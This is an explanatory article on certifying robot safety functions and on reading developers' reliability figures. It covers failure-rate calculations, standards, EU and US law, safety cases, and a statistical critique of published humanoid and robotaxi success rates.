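At level d, a safety function averages at least 10⁻⁷ but fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or one every one to ten million hours. A dangerous failure is a loss of protection, which can injure someone only if a person is in the way. Showing by trials that the rate is below even 10⁻⁶ would take about three million hours without a failure, so engineers calculate the rate instead.

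They start with the manufacturer's data on how often each component fails dangerously. The result also depends on the architecture, meaning how the components work together. Suppose one channel, a complete chain from sensor to motor switch, fails dangerously once in 100 years. A second channel can still stop the robot, and self-tests can find a fault in one channel before the other fails. In simplified form, the rate for two channels is

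rate ≈ (1 − *c*) × λ² × *T* + 0.02 × λ

where λ is the hourly failure rate of one channel, *c* is the share of faults that the self-tests catch, and *T* is the service life in hours. The first term covers a fault that stays hidden in one channel until the other also fails. The second covers a single cause that disables both channels, on the assumption that 2% of failures are of this kind. For 20 years of continuous running, the results are:

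| Design | Dangerous failures per hour | Level |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | c |
| Two channels, self-tests catch 60% of faults | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
| Two channels, self-tests catch 90% of faults | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ | e |

The components are equally reliable in all three designs. In the last one, shared causes account for half of the remaining failures. Designers show they have guarded against shared causes by scoring at least 65 out of 100 points on a list of measures. Because the score records precautions rather than a measured failure rate, the assumption behind half of that result is a matter of judgement. For designs that the standard's simple method does not fit, ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) describes a more flexible calculation with Markov models, which track how a system passes from one partly failed state to another.

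The engineers then add up the rates of all the parts the safety function needs. Suppose the tote robot's scanner and safety controller together have a rate of 0.9 × 10⁻⁷, and each motor drive has a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. A function that has to stop both wheels and all seven arm joints totals 11.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is too high for level d. If the designer defines one function for the wheels and another for the arm, the totals are 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ and 9.3 × 10⁻⁷, and both functions reach level d.

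IFA explains that the standard allows such a division in some circumstances, if the risk assessment supports it. The division doesn't change the hardware, so an assessor should examine how the designer defined the function before checking the arithmetic. If the wheels and the arm can hit a worker at the same moment, that may be a good reason to reject the division.

### What the trials have to show

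The calculation covers hardware that breaks, but a safety function can also fail because of a mistake in its design. A scanner mounted too high will always miss somebody lying on the floor, even if none of its parts fails. IFA attributes a large proportion of these design faults to software errors. The standard therefore requires careful development, and DGUV notes that every safety function needs at least a functional test in addition to the analysis.

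The 2023 edition also lists what the written definition of a safety function must contain. For the tote robot's stop function, the main items and their tests might be:

| Item | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any person or object inside the scanner's protective field | Person-detection trials in every field |
| Reaction | Brake to a standstill, then cut power to the motors | Stops at each speed and load |
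| Response time | 0.3 seconds | Timed recordings, including the slowest stop |
| Loss of power | Spring-loaded brakes hold the wheels and arm | Open the main switch with a 15 kg tote raised |
| Internal fault | Stop and refuse to restart | Disable one channel at a time |
| Restart | Only after a worker presses a reset button outside the field | Try to restart with a dummy inside the field |

An assessor can reject a design over one failed test, but passing every test does not establish the hourly failure rate, which has to be calculated. The trials are still needed because a safety function with excellent hardware may protect the wrong area.

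### Limiting a policy that nobody can certify

A learned policy does not fit this method, because its errors are not random hardware failures and engineers cannot find them by reading its code. DGUV reports that the software section of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for AI. According to DIN's summary, the 2026 draft revision of the truck standard does not cover hazards from "self-evolving behaviour or logic", and it gives AI as an example.

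The usual solution is to leave the policy out of the safety-related parts and enforce limits on what it can do. Drives with built-in safety functions can monitor speed, torque or position. If the policy commands 2 metres a second where the limit is 1.2, the drive detects the excess and stops the wheels. The assessor has to verify the limit but does not need to know why the command exceeded it.

This works only if the policy cannot influence the limit. If the scanner selects its detection field based on the load, and the load information comes from the policy, an error could select a field that is too short. The policy would then be part of the safety function, so the tote robot needs a separate load sensor.

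A limit also protects people only from the hazards it covers. The policy could stay within every speed and distance limit and still leave a 15 kg tote overhanging a high shelf, where it could fall an hour later. The maker could guard against this by fitting a raised lip to the shelves. Otherwise, the maker has to run trials of the policy itself to measure how often it leaves totes in dangerous positions.

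If the robot stops every few minutes for no visible reason, somebody will eventually tape over the scanner or find a way to shrink its field. The 2023 edition requires designers to minimise the motivation to defeat a safety function, so the team should treat the number of unnecessary protective stops per shift as a measure of safety as well as inconvenience.

### When cutting power is dangerous

The tote robot's safe state is simple, because it stands on its wheels with its brakes on. IFA points out that cutting power is not enough where an outside force such as gravity can still move the machine, as with a vertical axis. The tote robot's arm therefore needs brakes. A humanoid has the same problem with its whole body, which can fall when the power is cut.

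ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. By a rough calculation, if a humanoid 1.7 metres tall tips over like a rigid rod, its head hits the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), or about 7 metres a second, nearly six times the tote robot's driving speed. If an emergency stop cuts the power, the robot could fall, and the person who pressed the button may be the one most likely to be within reach.

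A humanoid could instead kneel before it cuts power. But if kneeling takes two seconds, the motors, joint sensors and balance software must keep working for two seconds after the fault. That makes them part of the safety function, so they must meet the required performance level, which is much harder to show for balance software than for a switch. The alternative is to keep people too far away for the robot to fall on them, which rules out most side-by-side work.

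Testers have to try both kinds of stop at the worst moments, such as mid-step, on a slope or while the robot is holding a heavy box out in front. They should record where the robot and its load land. A stop from steady standing shows little about these cases.

### Which standard covers which robot

| Robot | Safety standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm in a workplace | ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Both revised in 2025 |
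| Driverless truck in a workplace | ISO 3691-4 | 2023 edition current; revision in draft |
| Other mobile robot in a workplace | ISO 26058-1 | Working draft |
| Balancing robot in a workplace | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft |
| Service robot in a home or shop | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition current; replacement in final draft |

These are the latest stages the standards bodies gave in 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a September summary of a guide to European compliance, still listed ISO 25785-1 and the new ISO 13482 as unpublished. The new ISO 13482 needs only final approval, so a maker should check ISO's catalogue before starting work under the 2014 edition.

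The tote robot needs two of these standards, because its base is a driverless truck and its arm is an industrial robot. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a proposal on the website of the British standards body BSI, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility. The maker therefore has to do its own assessment of the combined robot, for instance of what happens if it brakes hard with its arm extended. The DIN draft of the truck standard, on which comments closed in September 2026, covers only trucks that have at least three wheels and stay stable without power, so a two-wheeled balancing version of the tote robot would fall outside it.

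According to BSI, three existing safety standards leave a gap for humanoids in factories: ISO 3691-4 excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover humanoids' movement from place to place, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industry. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to completion in 2028. According to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a parallel European project began in January 2026.

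Even when it is published, the standard will not cover every humanoid. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, and it leaves workplace integration to a later part. Another proposed standard, ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, excludes trucks and balancing robots, so it will not cover those humanoids either.

The choice of standard depends on the use as well as the machine. Le Fil Robotique notes that the same humanoid may fall under different standards on a production line and in a service role. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* covers personal and commercial services but not industrial or medical ones. BSI explains that experts had little experience of service robots in real use when they wrote the 2014 edition, so they paid too little attention to the hazards of particular types of robot.

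Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan for standards on testing, safety and other matters by 2028. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the Chinese government announced a consultation on projects to write mandatory standards for humanoids, including electrical and mechanical safety. These standards are still only planned, so no robot can comply with them yet.

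### Performance tests are not safety tests

ISO also publishes methods for measuring how well a robot works. ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2026), approved in July 2026, covers walking on legs. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reports that the standard's tests include stairs, slopes and obstacles. The standard is explicitly not intended for verifying safety requirements.

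Climbing a test staircase every time shows that a humanoid can climb that staircase with all its parts working, but not where it will fall if a knee motor fails halfway up. The final draft of ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* lets the tester choose which aspects of performance to measure, so a seller could publish its best results under the standard's name and omit the others.

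Some performance tests are easy to mistake for safety tests. StandICT.eu's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* describes the part of the standard on navigation, which measures how well a robot detects and avoids obstacles. Even if a robot's policy does this well, the robot still needs a stop function that works when the policy fails. ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2021), which covers handling objects, refers readers to separate standards for safety.

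### European law from January 2027

Standards are generally voluntary, but machines sold in the European Union must meet legal safety requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Pilz (2023), a maker of safety equipment, says the regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027.

EU law does not require an outside assessor for every machine. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists several assessment routes, ranging from internal production control, in which the manufacturer checks its own work, to examination by an independent body. A CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that its machine complies with EU law, may therefore rest entirely on the manufacturer's own assessment.

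The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires outside assessment for six categories of higher-risk machinery. These include safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. Cristal Standards (2025) notes in a company blog that the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term might cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also systems whose training ended before sale.

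The question does not arise for the tote robot as long as a scanner with fixed distance limits protects people and the learned policy only moves totes. If the maker replaced the scanner with a neural network that recognises people in camera images, the network would perform the safety function. Its training would have ended before sale, so whether it needed outside assessment would depend on how one reads the term. A cautious maker would ask an independent body before designing the robot, because a late answer could force a redesign.

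A manufacturer that follows a standard can gain a legal presumption that its machine meets the requirements the standard covers. It remains responsible for hazards the standard doesn't cover. The draft truck standard covers neither self-evolving behaviour nor protection against corruption of the control system, so the tote robot's maker would have to address both separately.

The EU's AI Act is a separate law with its own timetable. It originally classed AI as high-risk if the AI was a safety component of a machine that needed outside assessment. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Le Fil Robotique says the changes do not delay the Machinery Regulation. Guides from before the amendment may describe the overlap between the two laws incorrectly, so makers should check the amended text for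 the duties that still apply to machinery.

### American practice

The United States has no general approval scheme for robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no robot-specific regulation, but its general rules require employers to guard machines, cut power during maintenance and keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The duty to comply falls mainly on the warehouse that uses the tote robot, though the robot's maker may face lawsuits if somebody is hurt.

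Voluntary standards give more detailed requirements. R15.06 is the American counterpart of ISO 10218, and R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, including those with arms, so it suits the tote robot better than either ISO standard alone. An employer can use compliance as evidence of reasonable care, and customers may require compliance in a contract. The trade notice *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is also on sale to American buyers.

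Some makers want the system to remain voluntary. Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, head of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, has urged American policymakers to favour industry-led standards over binding rules. Agility has a commercial interest in that outcome, though voluntary standards can also be quicker to change as engineers learn more.

### Safety cases

Where no standard fits, a maker can write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 and written mainly with driverless vehicles in mind, takes this approach. It lists the subjects that a safety case must address and calls for independent assessment, but does not prescribe tests with pass marks.

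In a safety case, each test result supports a particular claim. Part of the tote robot's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The stop function fails less than once in a million hours | Component data, calculation and fault tests | A power supply that both channels share |
| It detects people in every likely posture | 300 trials with crouching, kneeling and lying dummies | A posture or type of clothing that nobody tried |
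| Totes seldom fall on people | Trials with the heaviest totes on the highest shelf | A customer with higher shelves |
| Staff can work normally beside the robot | Trials with participants; video of the 320-hour run | Workers who cover the scanner |

The common objection to safety cases is that they encourage people to look for evidence that a system is safe. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has made this argument, and the British inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people, supports it. The inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

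A fixed test has the opposite weakness. A robot can stop for both of the truck standard's cylinders and still hit a crouching worker, and the standard gives the maker no reason to look further. A safety case can require the maker to look for such failures, provided somebody has the job of proving the case wrong. The maker should let an independent reviewer fill in the last column of the table and choose some of the trials. It should also state in advance which results would make it withdraw a claim, such as a single missed dummy among the 300, because tests are not evidence for a claim if no result could change it.

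### What to retest after a change

A certificate or safety case describes one version of the robot. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires a functional safety plan that covers modifications as well as the original design. For each change, the team has to decide which evidence still applies:

| Change | Evidence that survives | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Component data, failure-rate calculation and rig tests of the stop function | Success rate, MTBI, recovery and encounters with people |
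| New scanner software or field size | Tests of the brakes and of contact force | Person detection, response time and rig stops; policy trials if the robot now stops more often |
| Heavier gripper | Person-detection trials, if the gripper blocks no sensor | Stopping distance, contact force, wear and policy trials |
| Identical spare part | All of it | A functional check |
| New warehouse | Tests of the robot's own hardware | The site's risk assessment and a set of trials there |

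The first row holds only if the stop function is separate from the policy. The team should confirm that the update left the safety software and its settings unchanged, and repeat a short functional test. Contact tests carry over only if a safety function limits the arm's speed, because a retrained policy might otherwise move faster and hit harder.

A driverless truck's safety depends on the building as well as the truck. A new site may have narrower aisles, a sloping floor or glass doors that interfere with the scanner. According to EVS, Estonia's standards body, the draft standard for these trucks specifies how to prepare the operating zone.

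Customers can also change the robot. According to IFA, an older machine has to meet the requirements for new machinery if its owner makes an essential change to it. The Machinery Regulation defines a *substantial modification* as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs further protection. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. Before a warehouse retrains the tote robot's policy on its own totes, it should therefore check whether the manufacturer planned for that.

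The evidence for the stop function may still hold after retraining, but the team has to repeat the 300 hours of testing without a dangerous approach. This takes about five days with four test robots working two shifts a day, so the maker cannot finish testing a new policy every day, even if it can train one that quickly.

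## Judging developers' reliability claims

A maker that trains policies faster than it can test them will still want to publish a success rate, and most buyers will see the rate without the test behind it. Before relying on it, a buyer should ask:

- How many attempts did the robot make, and what counted as one attempt?
- Where did it work, with which objects, and had it trained on them?
- Who scored the attempts?
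- What help did the robot get, on site or by remote control?
- How many robots and sites took part?
- Which attempts did the maker leave out?

Readers can answer several of these questions from Figure's 30-home test, and Tommoro published MTBI as well as success rates for Habilis-β. The best-known factory claims of 2026 let readers answer fewer of the questions.

### 96% on the Mercedes-Benz lines

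On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new vision-language-action (VLA) model. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable VLA. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial of the model on production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers, with a success rate of 96%.

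This is better evidence than a stage demonstration, because the robots worked with a customer's parts on its own lines at two plants. But 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran. The table shows how much the confidence bound for this claim, and for two others discussed below, depends on the missing number of attempts. It assumes independent trials.

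| Trials | Bound if 96% succeed | Bound if 98% succeed | Bound for a claim of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.9% | 90.9% | 94.2% (no failures) |
| 500 | 94.2% | 96.6% | 99.4% (no failures) |
| 5,000 | 95.5% | 97.6% | 99.8% (five failures) |

A buyer also needs to know whether the 96% is a success rate per bracket or per container. Suppose each container needs ten brackets. If the robot places each bracket correctly 96% of the time, it will fill only about 66% of containers without a mistake. If it fills 96% of containers correctly, its success rate per bracket is about 99.6%. A developer could report 96% for either robot, but the second makes roughly a tenth as many mistakes as the first.

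Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training for this job had greatly improved the model's performance, which then dropped only slightly on the real line (科创板日报, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). A factory with different parts should therefore expect weeks of training before it sees a similar rate.

DeepMind's laboratory results vary much more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. DeepMind also reported that success rates rose by between 30% and 100%, depending on the type of task. These are relative increases, so a rise from 30% to 60% counts as 100%.

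### Xiaomi's nut-loading station

Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, has published two results for the same job, so outsiders can see a trend. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) reports that two humanoids achieved a 90.2% success rate in a supervised three-hour trial at Xiaomi's car plant in March. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that the rate had risen to 98% by July at the station where the robot loads self-tapping nuts.

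The March report did not give the number of cycles, but at its stated cycle time of 76 seconds, three hours allow roughly 142. If Xiaomi scored every cycle and 128 succeeded, the lower confidence bound is about 85%. Christa notes in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* that it remains unclear how many cycles Xiaomi included in the July figure, what it counted as an error and whether it allowed for rework or human help. No independent party has reviewed the July figure.

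The improvement is still probably real. If the July test also had 142 cycles, chance alone would produce a rise this large only about one time in a hundred. This assumes that Xiaomi used the same scoring rule both times, and a more lenient rule could produce the same rise without any change in the robot.

Xiaomi also says the robot is now one percentage point behind human workers. That implies a human success rate of 99%, so the robot fails about twice as often. An eight-hour shift at the March pace has about 379 cycles. The robot would have failed in about 37 of them in March and eight in July, compared with four for a human worker.

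The 98% success rate applies to one station. On two newer tasks, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding parts bins, the robots succeed 90% of the time. A buyer with a new job for the robot should expect an initial success rate closer to 90% than to 98%.

### A day in a shop and nine days on a treadmill

Long public runs are harder to edit than short videos. On 2 and 3 November 2026, the Chinese robot maker AgiBot livestreamed six robots working for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that the robots completed 1,730 tasks and that participants put obstacles in their way and shook a container as a robot tried to pick up food.

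The shift showed that several robots could do useful work in an open shop, but only four of the six passed the assessment. The shelf-stocking robot could not keep up with sales, and the cleaning robot left its route and went outside after encountering a full rubbish bin.

Calculating a success rate from the 1,730 tasks would require knowing how many tasks the robots attempted. The total includes 683 greetings to customers, which are much easier than making coffee (147 tasks), and works out at only 12 tasks per robot per hour. TechSpot adds that it is unclear whether any robot needed charging, maintenance or human help during the 24 hours, so nobody can calculate an MTBI.

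Figure's walking test in October lasted much longer. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reports Adcock's announcement that a Figure 03 humanoid had walked on a treadmill for nine days, covering 348 miles in 1.2 million steps. Adcock described the test as a side project to run the robot until it broke and expose faults that short demonstrations miss. That is a sensible use of an endurance test, and the most useful result to publish would be which part failed first.

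If one robot walked for all 216 hours without a stoppage, the Poisson bound would support a mean time between stoppages of 72 hours. Figure has not said whether one robot did all the walking or whether anyone stopped it for maintenance. The robot also walked on a flat surface, with a power cable and nothing to carry. At best, the test is evidence that its legs can endure steady walking at about half a person's pace.

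In May, Figure livestreamed robots sorting 249,560 parcels over about 200 hours. Several robots took turns, each working for three or four hours. Rotating robots is a reasonable way to run a warehouse, but it tests the group rather than the endurance of one machine. The Mahjong robot's hardware errors became more frequent only after five and a half hours, and a robot that stops after four hours might never reach that point. To judge reliability from the parcel total, a buyer would also need to know how many parcels the robots dropped or misdirected and how often staff stepped in.

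### Claims of 99.9% and 100%

HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, an industry news site, carried a headline on 4 December 2026 that RoboForce had reached 99.9% success. The headline gives no task, trial count or conditions. If the percentage is an honestly rounded result, it must come from at least 667 trials, because a single failure in fewer trials would round to 99.8% or less. That minimum is well short of the 2,995 straight successes needed to support 99.9%. Until RoboForce publishes the task, trial count and conditions, the figure is no reason to prefer its robot to one with a documented 98% success rate.

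In April, AgiBot claimed reliability of more than 99.9% in a company release carried by the Australian news agency AAP. It also reported output of up to 310 units an hour and more than 140 hours of cumulative operation, which could amount to about 43,000 units. With that many units, chance would add little uncertainty to the figure unless the failures clustered.

The other figures in the release do not make clear what AgiBot counted. One operation takes 19 or 20 seconds, so a robot can perform at most about 190 an hour, and an output of 310 units requires either more than one unit per operation or more than one robot. The "cumulative" hours may also combine several machines. AgiBot reports "minimal human intervention" and downtime below 4%. In an eight-hour shift, 4% is 19 minutes, enough for four stoppages of nearly five minutes each. The tote robot's maker allows one intervention per shift,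 so a robot could match AgiBot's description and still miss that target.

A perfect score may apply to only part of a job. In June eight AgiBot robots loaded and unloaded tablets on a production line around the clock for several days. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that they told good products from defective ones with a 100% success rate. If only one tablet in 200 was defective, a robot that accepted every tablet would be right 99.5% of the time. The buyer needs to know how many tablets were defective, and the separate success rate for loading.

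The most useful of these claims is a simple count from PIABOT Robotics, which said its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without an error (reported in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*, 2026). If the tasks were independent, the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate per task is 99.87%, slightly short of 99.9%.

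But this was one shift, and the buyer should ask how many others the company ran. A robot that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of completing 2,283 without a failure. Over ten such shifts, it has about a 66% chance of at least one shift without a failure, which the company could then publish.

A robot's success rate can be almost meaningless if people helped it. HumanoidMegaHub describes a robot from the Swiss start-up Embodied AI as "teleoperated from day one" and already meeting 98% reliability benchmarks in factories. If people were steering the robot during those benchmarks, the 98% partly measures the operators' skill.

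Some makers publish volume instead of a failure rate. Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have unloaded 50 million boxes for customers and now handle about 800,000 a week (Robotics & Automation News, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026). Customers would be unlikely to use robots on that scale if they were useless, so this is good evidence of practical value but poor evidence of the failure rate. At a 99.9% success rate, the fleet would fail on about 800 boxes a week, and at 98%, about 16,000. Customers might accept either rate, depending on how long each failure takes to fix.

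### What a percentage means over a working day

Percentages close to 100 look alike, so a buyer should convert them into numbers of failures. The table shows these numbers for the tote robot, which handles 300 totes a shift. The yearly figure is for a warehouse with ten such robots working two shifts a day, 300 days a year.

| Success rate | Failures per shift, one robot | Failures per year, ten robots | Chance of completing ten steps |
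|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 12 | 72,000 | 66% |
| 98% | 6 | 36,000 | 82% |
| 99% | 3 | 18,000 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 1,800 | 99% |

If a robot attempts 300 tasks per shift and a worker spends five minutes on each failure, failures take up an average of 30 minutes of the worker's shift at a 98% success rate and a minute and a half at 99.9%.

The last column applies to jobs in which every step has to succeed. A robot that completes each step 99% of the time would complete a ten-step job about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), if failures are independent and it never recovers from one. If it recovered from half of its failed steps, the rate would be about 95%.

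Xinhua reports that robots from the sewing company Aitu separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time and that more than 98% of the resulting sewing meets the quality standard. Across both steps, about 95% of attempts therefore produce acceptable work. Aitu says the figures apply to a single product category and fabric type, so a buyer with other fabrics can't rely on them.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

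Waymo publishes a rate of harm instead of a rate of success, and compares it with the rate for human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo set out the method in a 2025 study of the first 56.7 million miles. In outline, it has four steps:

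1. Count every crash involving a driverless Waymo in which somebody reported an injury, whoever was at fault, and divide by the miles driven.
2. Calculate the same rate for human drivers in the same cities from police records and traffic data, using similar vehicles and roads and giving more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.
3. Raise the human rate to allow for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32% of the total.
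4. Compare the two rates.

The main problem with this comparison is possible bias, which could change the 82% figure by more than chance would. Suppose comparable human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles. They would have about 1,080 in 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction would leave about 194. Random variation in a count of that size would change the 82% by only two or three percentage points either way.

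The third step is an obvious target for critics because it raises the human rate. Without it, that rate would be 32% lower and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%, so the correction can't explain most of the result. Critics also point out that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car. The average driver is still the right comparison for estimating what would happen if Waymo's cars replaced ordinary traffic.

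The safety engineer Philip Koopman has long argued that fleets need far more miles before anyone can compare death rates. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

Waymo's staff can also advise a car remotely when it is unsure what to do. The injury rate therefore describes the whole service, including help from staff. A buyer who wanted to know how often a robot needs help would have to ask for that figure separately.

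Even with these reservations, Waymo's record is much stronger evidence than any of the factory claims. American rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, so outsiders can check the crash count. They still depend on Waymo for the mileage.

### The construction closure

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune, several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

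These incidents do not contradict the 82%, because they caused no injuries and so would not count as injury crashes. Even if such closures were very dangerous for the cars, the average would barely change. If one mile in 100,000 runs through a closure, Waymo's cars would drive 2,700 such miles in 270 million. At ten times the human injury crash rate of four per million miles, they would have about 0.1 extra injury crashes there, compared with a total of about 194.

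The failure was also systematic. Human drivers make different mistakes, but the cars in a fleet share software, so if one misreads a closure, the next may well do the same. If that error ever causes a crash, several cars could be involved before anybody stops them.

A factory success rate can hide a robot's consistent failure on one type of part. Suppose a carmaker uses 25 types of bracket equally often, and the robot handles 24 of them perfectly but always drops the last. It will score 96%, the same as a robot that drops one bracket in 25 at random. The factory could eliminate the first robot's failures by giving the difficult bracket to a person, but someone would have to watch the second robot all day. Buyers should therefore ask for results by object and condition, with the worst result shown beside the average.

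### How much developers should disclose

Developers have some good reasons to publish little. A carmaker may not want competitors to know how fast its line runs or how often it stops, and its contract with the robot's maker may forbid publication. The software also changes quickly. Xiaomi's reported failure rate fell from 9.8% to 2% in four months, so an independent report on the March version would have been badly out of date by July. A company that publishes its failures may also lose sales to a rival that doesn't.

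Customer confidentiality is a good reason to withhold a factory's name and its production line's speed, but not the number of attempts, the scoring rule or the number of interventions, which need not identify the customer. It also cannot explain missing details in tests that a company stages for publicity. AgiBot could report how often staff helped its robots in a shop it was already showing to the public, and Figure could report how many robots took turns on its treadmill.

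The argument about changing software is stronger, because fully testing every release may be impractical. But an old result is still useful if it includes a date and version number. Buyers can compare the next release with it, and several such results show whether the maker's updates usually improve reliability. A maker that says its software changes too fast to test is also admitting that it doesn't know how reliable the current version is.

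Independent testing can protect a customer's secrets while giving the public results that the maker did not produce. Beijing already makes it a condition of some subsidies. The city's economy and information technology bureau offers up to 500,000 yuan for the first use of a new robot, according to *机器人创新产品首试首用奖励申报说明*. Applicants must submit a test report from an accredited outside laboratory, covering the measures listed for that product in the city's catalogue. The developer and the first user may not own more than 20% of each other, which makes it harder for a company to present a subsidiary as an independent customer.

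Tests by an outside laboratory can still be biased. The maker may send its best robot or train the policy on the published test, so the laboratory should pick the robot from ordinary stock and keep some test objects and layouts secret. The laboratory also has to measure and report how well the robot works, since a safety certificate does not cover that.

The buyer can do some of the testing too. A warehouse considering the tote robot could ask, under a confidentiality agreement, for the complete log and video from several weeks that it chooses. It could then run 300 of its own totes in short sessions spread over a month, with its own staff keeping score. The trials would take about eight hours of robot time, which is far less trouble than buying ten robots and then finding that they fail with six totes a shift.
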